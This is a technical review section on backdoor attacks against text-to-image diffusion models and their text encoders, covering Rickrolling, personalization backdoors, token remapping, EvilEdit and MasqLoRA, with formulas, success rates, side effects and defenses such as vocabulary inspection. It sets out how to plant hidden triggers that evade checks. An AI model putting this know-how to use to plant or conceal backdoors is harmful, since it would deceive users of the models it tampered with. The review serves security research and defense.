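Struppek and colleagues (2022) tested only CLIP's text encoder, though they expected others to be vulnerable. Chen, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Just Enough*, applied the method to Stable Diffusion 3, which has three text encoders: a smaller and a larger CLIP encoder, and T5-XXL, which comes from a language model. They trained each encoder separately, with a Cyrillic o as the trigger, and tested every combination of tampered and clean encoders.

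Replacing the whole prompt succeeded 70% of the time when only the two CLIP encoders were tampered with, and 98% when T5-XXL was tampered with too. The two CLIP encoders were enough to change the style (100%), and the larger one alone was enough to turn a dog into another object (100%). Changing an action, such as turning "pointing" into "touching", succeeded only 76% of the time even with all three encoders tampered with. The tests for whole prompts and styles used 50 captions, so small differences in their success rates mean little.

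The number of encoders an attacker must backdoor seems to depend on how much of the original request the attacker wants to suppress, because any clean encoder still passes that request on. The object attack may have had an unfair advantage because its trigger sits inside the word "dog". A clean encoder may not recognize the word when it contains a Cyrillic letter, which would leave little to suppress.

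Extra encoders therefore offer some protection against a complete takeover, but not much against smaller changes. They also don't force an attacker to train many parameters. Chen, Jeong and colleagues got about the same success rates from add-ons with less than 0.2% as many trainable parameters as the three encoders together.

### Making an encoder forget

The same training can remove a concept if the trigger is a word that the model's owner wants to disable and the target text is empty. Struppek and colleagues did this with words linked to nudity, and the sample pictures for prompts with those words no longer showed any nudity. But a prompt about taking a shower could still lead to nudity, because it contains none of the disabled words.

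Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2023) used the method in *Defending Our Privacy With Backdoors* to remove people's names from CLIP. They chose celebrities whom CLIP could match to their photographs and trained the text encoder to treat each name as the word "human". They then gave CLIP photographs of each person and a list of names to choose from. CLIP had identified all of these people before the change and identified none afterwards, even when the researchers removed 64 names from one encoder. Clean similarity stayed above 0.99.

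They expect the backdoor to miss other ways of referring to a person, as it might miss "Terminator" for Arnold Schwarzenegger. A backdoor that responds to one exact string suits an attacker who controls the string, but it is less suitable for a defender who wants to remove a concept however it is worded.

### Drift on prompts without the trigger

An average clean similarity of 0.98 could mean that every prompt has moved a little or that a few have moved a lot. Chen and Zhu (2026), in *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers*, looked at which prompts move. Their semantic drift score for a prompt $y$ is

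$$D(y) = 1 - \cos\big(\tau(y),\,\tau'(y)\big)$$

with $\tau$ the clean encoder and $\tau'$ the tampered one, as before. A score of zero means that the prompt's embedding still points in the same direction. For any set of prompts, the average drift is simply one minus the average clean similarity, so the measure is hardly new. What's new is the choice of prompts.

They planted attribute backdoors in Stable Diffusion 1.4 with three targets: black-and-white photographs, blurry photographs and dogs. For each style, they combined 20 subjects with six descriptions of that style, such as "grayscale photo" or "monochrome photo", which gave 120 prompts close to the target in meaning. The control prompts used neutral descriptions such as "studio photo". For the dog target, they combined breeds and other dog words with neutral descriptions. None of these prompts contained the trigger.

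| Target | Mean drift near the target, divided by mean drift elsewhere |
|---|---|
| Black and white | 9.43 |
| Blur | 3.17 |
| Dog | 1.50 |

Even a ninefold difference in drift could be too small to do any harm, so Chen and Zhu also generated pictures from both models with the same starting noise and used an untouched copy of CLIP to score how well each picture fitted its prompt. With the backdoor meant to produce black-and-white pictures when triggered, scores fell significantly more for prompts near the target than for the controls ($t=-3.61$, $p<0.001$). The worst losses were around 0.10, about a third of the score. In one example, the tampered model drew a color picture for "a black and white photo of a cat", even though the prompt didn't contain the trigger.

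For the dog, the test found no difference ($t=0.21$, $p=0.83$). Chen and Zhu argue that the worst-affected prompts still fail severely, but their numbers barely support this. The loss at the worst 5% mark was 0.0261 for dog prompts and 0.0229 for the controls. At the worst 1% mark, the controls did slightly worse than the dog prompts. Chen and Zhu report no such test for blur.

### Why the damage gathers around the target

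Almost no English prompt contains a stray Cyrillic letter, so ordinary users won't notice even if the encoder is badly distorted around the trigger. Ordinary prompts land in the region around the target much more often, for example when someone asks for a grayscale picture of a car. Training has to move a huge variety of triggered captions into this region by changing weights that ordinary prompts also use. The stay-normal loss limits the damage only for the captions it is computed on, and general captions seldom mention black-and-white pictures.

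Chen and Zhu describe the effect with a first-order approximation. Let $\Delta(y)=\tau'(y)-\tau(y)$ be the shift in a prompt's embedding. For a prompt that differs from the target text $y_g$ by a small change in meaning $\delta$,

$$\Delta(y_g+\delta)\approx \Delta(y_g) + J\,\delta$$

where the matrix $J$ says how quickly the shift changes as one moves away from the target. They argue that the first term is small, because the student only has to bring triggered prompts to the target and has no reason to move the target itself. The second term can still be large, so the neighbors move more than the center does.

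Their measurements fit this account. Small changes of wording altered the shift more around black-and-white prompts than around the controls, and the shifts lay mostly along a few directions. For the dog backdoor, the shifts were spread over more directions. Chen and Zhu suggest that a style is a quality many prompts share, so distorting it affects all of them, while an object occupies a more compact region. This is plausible, but the measurements don't prove what caused the shifts.

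If they are right, the check that Hintersdorf and colleagues ran on their name-removal method was less reassuring than it seemed. It showed that the embeddings of the target phrases had not changed, but under this account those embeddings should change least. A better test would have checked the embeddings of related words such as "man" or "woman".

Damage can also affect words related to the trigger rather than the target. *Nightshade* (2023) poisons training data so that a model draws the wrong thing for an ordinary word. Poisoning "dog" also spoiled "puppy" and "husky", because the trigger has a meaning of its own and therefore has neighbors with related meanings. Similarly, when a trigger is made of ordinary words, edits to the cross-attention layers can affect fragments of it. Deliberately erasing a concept can also damage its neighbors. *Erasing More Than Intended?* (2025) reports that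 after one method erased "cat", CLIP recognized only 27% of the model's tigers, down from 100%, but still recognized every house. A Cyrillic o avoids this problem because it has no neighbors that an English speaker would use.

### Why general averages miss it

If one caption in a hundred asked for a black-and-white picture, and each of those pictures lost 0.10 of its CLIP score, the average over all captions would fall by only 0.001, which nobody would notice. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) makes the same criticism of work on concept erasure, arguing that most of what MS-COCO captions mention has little to do with the erased concept, so tests on those captions miss harm to closely related concepts.

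FID also doesn't measure whether images match their prompts. If a user asks for a black-and-white photograph of a cat and the model produces a realistic color one, the mistake hardly affects FID. The good FID values for look-alike triggers are therefore compatible with Chen and Zhu's findings.

### Two styles and one object

Chen and Zhu conclude that tampering with an encoder causes lasting damage beyond the trigger, especially to styles. The black-and-white result is good evidence that this can happen, but three targets are too few to show that it usually does, or that styles in general suffer more than objects. Both styles are properties of photographs, and the only object is a dog. The 120 prompts in each set are also less varied than you might expect, because "grayscale photo" and "monochrome photo" are nearly the same request. Work on concept erasure also suggests that the damage varies.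 *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) found that the harm to other concepts depended heavily on what the erased concept was mapped to.

A more basic weakness is that the comparison, within each tampered model, is between prompts near the target and different, neutral prompts. Black-and-white prompts might drift more than neutral ones after any change to the encoder. Chen and Zhu did fine-tune a clean encoder harmlessly for comparison, but they evaluated it on general prompts. A more informative test would run the black-and-white prompts through the encoder with the blur backdoor, and the blur prompts through the one with the black-and-white backdoor. If each set drifted most under its own backdoor, that would be much stronger evidence that the target determines which prompts are damaged most.

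They do offer some evidence from other attacks. In their reproduction of Nightshade, prompts near the target also drifted more than the controls. They found a similar pattern in an attack on an image encoder, where the target was a lorikeet and pictures of other birds drifted slightly more than pictures of lorikeets. By contrast, a black-and-white backdoor that added a new token without changing the encoder's weights did little harm to black-and-white prompts, which fits the idea that the damage comes from changing weights that all prompts share.

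Chen and Zhu point out that disabling the trigger wouldn't repair these shared weights. A model could therefore pass a test for the backdoor and still draw grayscale requests in color. The Rickrolling attack changes only the text encoder, so restoring the original encoder is a simpler remedy that removes both the backdoor and the drift.

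## A placeholder token with no meaning of its own

The placeholder "[V]" has no meaning in Stable Diffusion until personalization assigns it one, and the attack by Huang and colleagues uses this step to assign the wrong meaning. If every picture captioned "[V] car" shows one particular dog, the model learns to generate that dog when prompted with "[V] car".

The attack was designed to plant a target as specific as one person's face, with little training and a handful of pictures. BadT2I's object backdoors needed hundreds of captioned pictures and produced a generic cat rather than a particular one.

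The attack works differently with Textual Inversion and with DreamBooth, because only Textual Inversion adds the placeholder to the vocabulary.

### Textual Inversion learns one new vector

The attacker first adds "[V]" to the vocabulary, where it gets the next free number. The text encoder's table of embeddings gains one row, a vector $v$ for the new token. The attacker then adds noise to pictures of the target $g$, gives the denoising network a caption $y(v)$ that contains the new token, and adjusts $v$ until the network estimates the noise well:

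$$v^{*} = \arg\min_{v}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z^{g}_t, t, \tau(y(v))) \rVert_2^2\,\right]$$

This is the ordinary training objective, except that only $v$ changes. *An Image is Worth One Word* (2022), which introduced Textual Inversion, keeps the rest of the model frozen, so training searches for a vector that makes the unchanged network draw something like the target. *DreamBooth* points out that this limits the method to what the frozen network can express.

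*Backdooring Textual Inversion for Concept Censorship* (2023) reports that an embedding for Stable Diffusion 1.5 is around 30 KB, compared with more than 5 GB for a model trained with DreamBooth. To use it, a user only has to add the embedding to the model's dictionary.

### DreamBooth retrains the network around old tokens

With DreamBooth, the tokenizer still splits "[V]" into the same three tokens as before. In the version Huang and colleagues use, the text encoder stays frozen, so the embeddings for "[V] car" are the same before and after the attack. The attacker retrains the denoising network to draw the target when it receives those embeddings.

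These embeddings include the one for "car", which already makes the network draw cars. Training now teaches the network to draw a dog for the same prompt. Huang and colleagues argue that, because of this conflict, the network sometimes draws a car and sometimes the dog.

*DreamBooth* had already found a similar conflict in harmless personalization when it trained Google's Imagen model on five subjects with the right noun, a wrong noun or no noun in the caption. It used DINO, an image-recognition network that is better than CLIP at telling similar objects apart, to measure how closely the generated pictures resembled the real subject. The similarity was 0.744 with the right noun, 0.454 with a wrong one and 0.303 with none. Calling a backpack a "can" sometimes produced cylindrical backpacks. The backdoor always uses a wrong noun, because it is meant to make "car" produce something else.

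DreamBooth also has a kind of stay-normal term. The original model first generates a set of ordinary cars, and the network trains on those alongside the pictures of the target. In the notation used so far, the loss is

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z^{g}_t, t, \tau(\text{"a [V] car"})) \rVert_2^2\right] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z^{\text{car}}_t, t, \tau(\text{"a car"})) \rVert_2^2\right]$$

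The second half protects only the word "car". *Zero-Day Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Personalization* (Huang, Guo and Juefei-Xu, 2023), an earlier version of the same paper, mentions using this term with the noun from the trigger, but the published version does not. This omission matters for the results on clean prompts.

### Success rates

Huang and colleagues tested two triggers, "[V] car" and "[V] fridge", with five targets each. They generated 100 pictures for each combination and used CLIP to classify each picture as closer to the trigger's noun or to the target's category. For clean prompts, they generated 100 pictures for each of seven categories (the five targets plus cars and fridges) and counted how often CLIP recognized the object named in the prompt.

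All figures in the table are percentages. The fourth column shows how often the DreamBooth model could still draw the trigger's noun, such as a plain car. The last column shows that model's average over all categories except its own target.

| Trigger and target | Success, Textual Inversion | Success, DreamBooth | Trigger's noun on clean prompts, DreamBooth | Six categories on clean prompts, DreamBooth |
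|---|---|---|---|---|
| "[V] car", backpack | 99 | 85 | 24 | 57 |
| "[V] car", bowl | 99 | 44 | 1 | 33 |
| "[V] car", can | 99 | 99 | 0 | 1 |
| "[V] car", clock | 100 | 74 | 12 | 19 |
| "[V] car", dog | 100 | 77 | 15 | 21 |
| "[V] fridge", backpack | 100 | 89 | 1 | 40 |
| "[V] fridge", bowl | 100 | 100 | 2 | 50 |
| "[V] fridge", can | 100 | 100 | 0 | 7 |
| "[V] fridge", clock | 100 | 98 | 0 | 32 |
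| "[V] fridge", dog | 100 | 100 | 0 | 1 |

Textual Inversion almost never fails. In a longer version of the test, with 15 targets, Huang and colleagues found an average success rate of 99.3% across both triggers, with a low of 93% for a toy duck. DreamBooth averaged 85% with "[V] car" and 99% with "[V] fridge".

But these rates don't show that the model drew the intended dog. CLIP only classified each image as "car" or "dog", so any dog counted as a success. The claim that the attack reproduces one specific object, which is its main advantage over BadT2I, is based on example pictures. Other evidence suggests that Textual Inversion is weaker at this. In *DreamBooth*'s user study of which method better reproduced a particular subject, 68% of the answers favored DreamBooth and 22% Textual Inversion. That study used matching nouns, so the gap may be different for a backdoor, but Textual Inversion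 could still draw the intended dog less accurately despite its higher success rate.

Huang and colleagues also compare their 99.3% with 69.4% for BadT2I. The 69.4% is exactly the average of the two object backdoors that Zhai and colleagues reported (65.8% and 73.0%), so it seems to come from their paper rather than from a new test. Zhai and colleagues used different triggers, different targets and a different classifier. I expect Textual Inversion would also do better in a fair comparison, but these two numbers can't establish by how much.

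### Clean prompts

For Textual Inversion, CLIP recognized the requested object at least 97% of the time in every category and for every model. This is expected, because the new vector has no effect on a prompt without the token. The small differences in the results come from different random noise.

DreamBooth did far worse. Leaving out each model's own target, average accuracy ranged from 6% for fridges to 43% for dogs, compared with 94% to 100% for the untouched model. FID showed the same pattern. Huang and colleagues computed it against pictures from the untouched model instead of photographs, which tests more directly whether the model still behaves as before. Two batches from the untouched model differed by 6 to 18, depending on the category. The averages for Textual Inversion were in the same range, and those for DreamBooth were between 66 and 95.

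The DreamBooth model with "[V] fridge" as its trigger and a dog as its target drew recognizable dogs for all 100 prompts that asked for a dog. It drew a recognizable clock for 5% of the prompts that asked for one and a car for 1%, but never a backpack, bowl, can or fridge. A model that drew the dog for every prompt would score about the same, and it would also have a perfect attack success rate. Huang and colleagues don't say what the wrong pictures showed, so more general damage to the model is also possible.

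The same damage may explain why "[V] fridge" worked better than "[V] car". All five DreamBooth models with the fridge trigger could barely draw a fridge anymore, so the word would have interfered little with the target. The model trained to draw a bowl for "[V] car" doesn't fit this explanation. It drew a recognizable car for only 1% of plain requests for a car, yet CLIP classified 56% of its triggered pictures as cars rather than bowls. Perhaps many of them resembled neither, and CLIP had to choose one.

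The severe damage to "car" is also odd if training included a term to protect it. If Huang and colleagues dropped that term for the published experiments, the comparison is unfair to DreamBooth. The term does help in ordinary personalization. Across 15 subjects, *DreamBooth* found that random members of a class resembled the subject in the training pictures less with the term (a similarity of 0.493) than without it (0.664). So the results show that this particular DreamBooth attack ruins the model, but a more careful one might do less harm.

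### Mixing in ordinary pictures

Huang and colleagues also tested training sets in which only some of the pictures showed the target, a dog. Each set had six pictures, and the rest were ordinary pictures from the untouched model, for example cars when the trigger was "[V] car". The table gives the success rate in percent.

| Method and trigger | 1 dog | 2 dogs | 3 dogs | 4 dogs | 5 dogs | 6 dogs |
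|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textual Inversion, "[V] car" | 1 | 1 | 75 | 73 | 98 | 100 |
| Textual Inversion, "[V] fridge" | 0 | 2 | 49 | 77 | 99 | 100 |
| DreamBooth, "[V] car" | 0 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 15 | 77 |
| DreamBooth, "[V] fridge" | 0 | 1 | 60 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Including one or two dog pictures among the six had practically no effect with either method. This is mildly reassuring for people who personalize a model with pictures from the internet, because a stranger who slips one wrong picture into the set will probably have no effect. Huang and colleagues consider an attacker who chooses all the pictures and so doesn't face this problem.

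They also say that the attack may need only a single picture of the target. The experiment doesn't test that, since it used the single dog picture alongside five ordinary ones. It also covers only one target, so the exact point at which the backdoor starts to work could differ for a clock or a face.

### Taking the trigger apart

The effect of each part of a trigger on its own matters for false triggers. For the following cases, Huang and colleagues provide only example pictures and report no false trigger rates.

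Huang and colleagues first used Textual Inversion to tie "[V]" alone to a specific drinks can. Both "[V]" and "[V] can" then produced that can, while "can" and "car" on their own gave normal pictures. "[V] car" produced cars with a texture like the can's, presumably because "car" determined the shape and the placeholder influenced the surface. Huang and colleagues consider this a weakness, because someone who combines the placeholder with other words could notice features of the target in the images.

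The leak disappeared when "[V] dog" became the trigger for the same can. "Dog" and "can" stayed normal, and "[V] can" no longer produced the target. This is because the attacker registers the whole string "[V] dog" as one new vocabulary entry. That string doesn't occur in "[V] can", so the tokenizer uses the old tokens instead, and the learned vector isn't used.

"Beautiful car" works in the same way. It looks like two common words, but after the attack the tokenizer treats it as a single new token with its own vector. "Beautiful", "car" and "dog" keep their old entries and still produce the same pictures as before. When attackers instead add a word-pair trigger by editing a model's weights, the two words remain separate tokens. Users should also be able to avoid the "beautiful car" trigger easily by accident, because a prompt like "a beautiful red car" doesn't contain the registered string,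 although Huang and colleagues didn't test such prompts.

In the longer version of the paper, "small nice cat" produced a toy duck while "small cat" still produced a cat, and "young people" produced the face of a well-known politician. Huang and colleagues imagine someone who downloads a backdoored model, teaches it to draw their own pet and then asks for the pet on a "beautiful lawn". The user doesn't know that this phrase, which people type of their own accord, triggers something indecent.

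In the earlier version's DreamBooth experiments, the triggers "[V]" and "[V] car" each produced the target dog only some of the time, and most of the effect of "[V] car" came from "[V]". Using "beautiful car" as the trigger also changed the images produced by "beautiful" and "car" when each was used alone. This is expected because DreamBooth creates no separate entry for the phrase, and a network that learns to draw a dog for the pair can easily carry this over to each word. DreamBooth also fails to plant emotion words as triggers.

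Huang and colleagues also concluded from example pictures that a "[V] car" backdoor leaves the model's concept of a car intact. In the published measurements, however, the corresponding model drew a recognizable car only 15% of the time. The two experiments may have differed in their training, but the measurements are better evidence because they are based on 100 pictures rather than a few selected ones.

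### Pointing an old token somewhere else

An attacker can also plant a backdoor in the vocabulary without training anything. The tokenizer uses a list that assigns a number to every string, and somebody with access to the file can give "toy" another word's number. He, Jiang and colleagues did this to Stable Diffusion 1.4 in *Weaponizing Tokens* (2025). The encoder then receives the same numbers for "a boy holds a toy" as if the user had typed the other word in place of "toy". The trigger can be an ordinary word or a look-alike character such as a Greek alpha.

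This is the simplest backdoor so far, but it can only replace one word with another already in the vocabulary, so it can't teach the model what a particular dog looks like. To attack many words at once, He and colleagues used a language model to choose replacements that would fit the sentence grammatically and produce harmful pictures.

They remapped 200 trigger words and generated five pictures for each. A safety classifier judged 96.87% of the pictures harmful. The model treats each triggered prompt as if it contained the replacement word itself, so the remaining 3% are probably cases where the original model would also have drawn something harmless, or where the classifier made a mistake.

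On clean prompts, FID (17.12) and CLIP score (26.85) were identical to those of the untouched model. This is true almost by definition, because clean prompts contain none of the triggers and nothing else has changed. But after the attack, nobody can get a picture of a toy by typing "toy", and with 200 words remapped this way, users would soon notice that something was wrong. A look-alike character avoids this problem, but someone has to put it in the prompt.

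In the same experiment, He and colleagues measured only 73.2% for the attack of Huang and colleagues, who had reported 99.3%. The difference probably comes from the choice of method. He and colleagues list about 860 million modified parameters for the attack, which suggests that they retrained the denoising network as DreamBooth does, whereas Textual Inversion would have changed a single vector. They also found that clean FID got worse, which can't happen with Textual Inversion. (Their text gives this FID as 18.51 and their table as 21.74.) The 73.2% is therefore no evidence against the stronger Textual Inversion version of the attack.

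ONION, the filter that deletes words that seem out of place in a prompt, did little against remapping. Depending on how strict it was, it removed between 10% and 23% of the ordinary trigger words and between 26% and 32% of the look-alike characters. It also made normal pictures worse at every setting. A word like "toy" fits naturally into a sentence about a child, so a language model has no basis for flagging it.

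Remapping can also protect people. In a test by He and colleagues, celebrities' names were pointed to general descriptions, so that a prompt with a name produced some other person. The pictures' average similarity to the real person, measured by a face-recognition network, fell from 0.316 with the original model to 0.021. Hintersdorf and colleagues had removed names from CLIP for the same purpose, but they had to retrain the encoder. Huang and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that a company could tie a secret placeholder to its logo and later use it to prove that a model is its own.

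### What the vocabulary reveals

Someone who has the model's files can look for a backdoor in the list of tokens. In the earlier version of their paper, Huang and colleagues say this works against Textual Inversion, because only the new tokens can be triggers and a defender can test each of them. In the published version, they argue instead that the victim doesn't know which tokens are new and can't easily find them among tens of thousands.

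The earlier view seems closer to the truth, at least for Stable Diffusion. CLIP's original vocabulary is public, so a defender can automatically compare it with the model's vocabulary and see every added entry. A model without a backdoor may also have extra tokens, but few enough to test by generating pictures. An entry such as "beautiful car" would stand out even without a test, because CLIP's vocabulary consists of words and fragments of words, not phrases. The comparison requires access to the model's files, so people who use a model through a website can't make it, and they have no practical way of trying every possible trigger.

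Remapping a token doesn't change the length of the tokenizer's vocabulary, so a defender can't detect it by counting entries and has to check that every string still has its original number. If any number has changed, restoring the official tokenizer removes the backdoor completely. This also disables a trigger planted with Textual Inversion, because the tokenizer would again split "[V] car" into its old pieces and the learned vector would never reach the network.

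DreamBooth doesn't change the vocabulary, so inspecting it reveals nothing. Huang and colleagues point out that any existing token or combination of tokens could be the trigger. But a defender could become suspicious of the models in their experiment without finding the trigger, just by asking for a plain fridge. Nine of the ten models drew a recognizable one at most 11% of the time.

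## Two ordinary words that act only together

"Beautiful car" was a single vocabulary entry in the attack by Huang and colleagues, so its two words never had to work as a pair. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *EvilEdit*, leave the vocabulary alone. After their attack on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the tokenizer still splits "beautiful cat" into two common tokens, but the model draws a zebra for the phrase. It should still draw a cat for "a photo of a cat" and a flower for "a photo of a beautiful flower". (Word combinations can also add a bias to a picture and leave its subject in place.)

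A trigger like this contains no odd characters and adds nothing to the token list, so checks for look-alike letters and new placeholders don't detect it. The attacker doesn't have to slip it into a prompt, because people type such phrases themselves. In another of Wang and colleagues' examples, "stop sign" produces speed limit signs. Someone who used these images to train a traffic-sign recognizer without looking at them would teach it to mistake speed limit signs for stop signs.

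The hard part is keeping either word from triggering the backdoor alone, because the embedding of "beautiful cat" is similar to that of "cat".

### Editing the projections

Wang and colleagues change only the key and value projections in the cross-attention layers, which hold about 2.2% of the denoising network's parameters. Write $W$ for one of these matrices, $W'$ for its edited version, and $c_{tr}$ and $c_{ta}$ for the embeddings of the trigger and the target. The simplest form of the attack minimizes

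$$\lVert W'c_{tr} - Wc_{ta} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert W' - W \rVert^2$$

The first term makes the edited matrix map the trigger to the output that the original matrix gave for the target. The second sums the squared changes to the matrix's entries, so it discourages large edits but doesn't protect any particular prompt.

Neither term needs pictures or captions, and a formula gives the exact minimum, so the attacker can compute the new matrices directly in about a second. The target can also be a picture. In that case, Wang and colleagues first use Textual Inversion to find an embedding that makes the original model draw something like it, then use that embedding as $c_{ta}$.

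### Why pairs leak

If the trigger has a single embedding vector, the minimum is

$$W' = W + \frac{W(c_{ta}-c_{tr})\,c_{tr}^{\top}}{\lambda + |c_{tr}|^2}$$

Multiplying this by some other embedding $c$ shows what the edit does to the rest of the language:

$$W'c = Wc + \frac{c_{tr}\cdot c}{\lambda + |c_{tr}|^2}\,\big(Wc_{ta} - Wc_{tr}\big)$$

The bracket at the end is the step from the trigger's old projection to the target's. The projection of every other embedding moves by a fraction of that step, and the fraction grows with the embedding's overlap with the trigger, $c_{tr}\cdot c$. The formula contains no test of whether both words are present.

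Suppose, for illustration, that all embeddings have length one and $\lambda = 0.1$. An embedding with an overlap of 0.1 then moves by 9% of the step, and one with an overlap of 0.8 moves by 73%. If "cat" overlaps with "beautiful cat" by 0.8, a prompt for just a cat could easily produce the backdoor's target.

EvilEdit limits this with what Wang and colleagues call a protected whitelist, which contains each word of the trigger. For every word on the list, with embedding $c_i$, the objective gains a term that keeps its projection where it was:

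$$\lVert W'c_{tr} - Wc_{ta} \rVert^2 + \sum_i \lVert W'c_i - Wc_i \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert W' - W \rVert^2$$

The next table continues the illustration with one protected word. The overlaps are invented, and the last two columns follow from the two objectives.

| Embedding | Overlap with trigger | Overlap with protected word | Shift, simple edit | Shift, with protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The trigger | 1.0 | 0.8 | 91% | 81% |
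| A close variant of the trigger | 0.9 | 0.8 | 82% | 61% |
| The protected word | 0.8 | 1.0 | 73% | 14% |
| A phrase less like the protected word | 0.7 | 0.5 | 64% | 65% |
| An unrelated phrase | 0.1 | 0.1 | 9% | 5% |

The protected word is now fairly safe, and the trigger loses little of its effect. But a close variant, which might be "lovely cat", still moves most of the way. The phrase in the fourth row, perhaps "beautiful dog", moves slightly more than before, because the edit can no longer act through what "beautiful cat" shares with "cat". It must act through what distinguishes them, which other phrases can also share. EvilEdit would also protect "beautiful", which should help here, but it protects only the trigger's own words.

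Word order matters as well. The encoder computes each word's vector from that word and the ones before it, so after the same opening words, "beautiful" has the same vector whether "cat" or "flower" follows. An edit that changes this vector affects both phrases. Only the vectors from "cat" onwards can encode that the two words occurred together.

These percentages don't measure EvilEdit itself. Wang and colleagues use $\lambda = 1$ by default, and real embeddings don't have length one. They also tried values from 0.001 to 1,000 and describe the attack's performance as relatively stable. With embeddings of length one, the trigger itself would move only 0.1% of the way at $\lambda = 1{,}000$, so real embeddings must be much longer. When $|c_{tr}|^2$ is much larger than $\lambda$, the simple edit shifts any other embedding of the same length by roughly its cosine similarity to the trigger, and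 the exact value of $\lambda$ hardly matters. The simple formula also doesn't predict what happened at $\lambda = 0.001$, where the real model became useless for ordinary prompts. A likely reason is that the real edit has to meet constraints on several similar vectors at once, and with such a small penalty it can do so only by changing the matrix drastically.

### What Wang and colleagues measured

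An image classifier recognized a zebra in all 1,000 pictures generated for "a photo of a beautiful cat". When the target was one specific photograph of a zebra, the success rate was again 100%, although the classifier would have accepted any zebra. Sample pictures show the trigger working in longer sentences and at different positions.

On 10,000 MS-COCO captions, the edited model had an FID of 16.29 and a CLIP score of 26.31, compared with 16.16 and 26.33 for the original model. Its LPIPS was 0.16, while the three other attacks in the comparison ranged from 0.20 to 0.51, so its pictures stayed closest to the original model's.

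This shows that the edit does little harm to prompts in general, but a pair trigger should do most of its damage to prompts about cats and beautiful things. Wang and colleagues offer only sample pictures for those prompts and report no false trigger rate. In the samples, "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a beautiful flower" could both set off the backdoor without the whitelist, and both gave the right subject with the whitelist. Chen and colleagues used a similar term for described scenes, and it prevented most false triggers. This kind of protection can therefore work well, but their result doesn't cover "lovely cat".

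Wang and colleagues put five backdoors into one model and still measured 99.5% success. Those triggers joined a rare token to a noun, as in "cf cat", so the test shows little about pairs of common words. The pictures the model made from prompts without a trigger drifted further from the original model's with each added backdoor.

They also fine-tuned the edited model on captioned cartoon pictures to test whether this would remove the backdoor. It mostly survived, with a success rate of "up to" 90% according to the introduction and "up to" 80% according to the section on the experiment. A user who fine-tunes a downloaded model on their own pictures therefore can't count on this to remove the backdoor.

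### An edit to "cat" alone

*REDEditing* (Guo, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested EvilEdit under harsher conditions, with "cat" as the trigger and "zebra" as the target. EvilEdit protects nothing when the trigger is a single token, so the results show how an unprotected edit to a common word behaves but don't measure how well the whitelist works. The test used 100 different prompts, whereas Wang and colleagues measured their success rate with one sentence template.

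The table sets their figures beside those of Wang and colleagues. FID is for prompts without the trigger.

| Attack | Success (%), Wang and colleagues | FID, Wang and colleagues | Success (%), Guo and colleagues | FID, Guo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untouched model) | 0 | 16.16 | 0 | 19.47 |
| Rickrolling | 98.4 | 17.11 | 80.4 | 30.11 |
| BadT2I | 47.5 | 16.52 | 42.6 | 46.52 |
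| Personalization | 69.8 | 21.06 | 61.1 | 41.15 |
| EvilEdit | 100 | 16.29 | 82.0 | 45.48 |
| REDEditing | – | – | 91.3 | 25.34 |

In Guo and colleagues' test, which used "cat" as the trigger, EvilEdit more than doubled FID, and its CLIP score on clean prompts fell from 30.89 to 21.77. This could reflect severe leakage from EvilEdit's method, but BadT2I, which doesn't edit matrices by formula, did just as badly, even though it had left FID almost unchanged in Wang and colleagues' comparison. Perhaps "cat" is a damaging trigger for any method, since it is so common and has so many neighbors in meaning. The two papers also seem to have used different versions of Stable Diffusion. Guo and colleagues didn't test the pair "beautiful cat" on the same model, which would have separated these explanations.

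The REDEditing attack deliberately moves related ideas along with the trigger. A language model lists matching facts about the two concepts, for example that cats like fish and zebras like grass, and the edit redirects each fact about cats to its counterpart about zebras. The attack aims to produce a believable picture for "a man feeds a cat", where EvilEdit tends to produce odd mixtures. A second part of the objective keeps the target's projections fixed, and a last step steers the edit away from the trigger's old features.

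Adding these parts one after another lowered FID from 45.48 to 33.29, 30.77 and finally 25.34. The first step brought the largest improvement, but it added both the matching facts and the protection of the target, so either could be the cause. Guo and colleagues write that the final FID differs from the clean model's by less than 1.3%, but in their table it is 30% higher.

Another of their results makes the FID figures hard to trust. Editing every key and value projection gave an FID of 25.34, but editing only the first cross-attention layer gave 136.75. They attribute the higher score to the unedited layers mixing the old concept with the new one. That explanation makes sense for triggered pictures, but a smaller edit should do less damage on clean prompts. If some triggered pictures got into the FID test, the figures would overstate the harm to clean prompts.

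### "Cool car" in an add-on file

An EvilEdit victim has to download a whole tampered model. *When LoRA Betrays* (Lyu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) instead puts a pair trigger into a LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a small add-on file that people load on top of a model they already have. The file stores two thin matrices for each weight matrix it changes, and the software adds their product to the original weights. Sites such as Civitai and Hugging Face host many LoRAs, and a popular file can be downloaded hundreds of thousands of times.

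A MasqLoRA attacker hides the backdoor in a file that does something useful, such as drawing attractive cars. The prompt "a photo of a car" produces a car, but "a photo of a cool car" produces a cat, a dog or a plane, depending on which target they chose.

Lyu and colleagues first trained an ordinary LoRA on a mixture of car pictures captioned "car" and target pictures captioned "cool car". The attack succeeded only 5.4% of the time. The two captions have similar embeddings, so the two sets of pictures pull the same weights in opposite directions.

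Their remedy is to change the trigger's embedding directly. Write $s_{ta}$ for the cosine similarity between the trigger's new embedding and the target's original one, and $s_{car}$ for its similarity to the original embedding of "car". An extra loss,

$$L_{\text{align}} = (1 - s_{ta})^2 + (1 + s_{car})^2,$$

pulls "cool car" towards "cat" and pushes it away from "car". The usual noise-prediction loss continues alongside it, with extra weight on the target pictures in the early, noisy steps of drawing, when the overall layout takes shape. The add-on therefore changes both the text encoder and the denoising network.

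| Method, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Success (%) | CLIP score on clean prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA without a backdoor | 0 | 32.36 |
| Ordinary LoRA trained on the mixture | 5.4 | 32.26 |
| MasqLoRA | 99.8 | 31.42 |
| EvilEdit | 98.3 | 28.31 |

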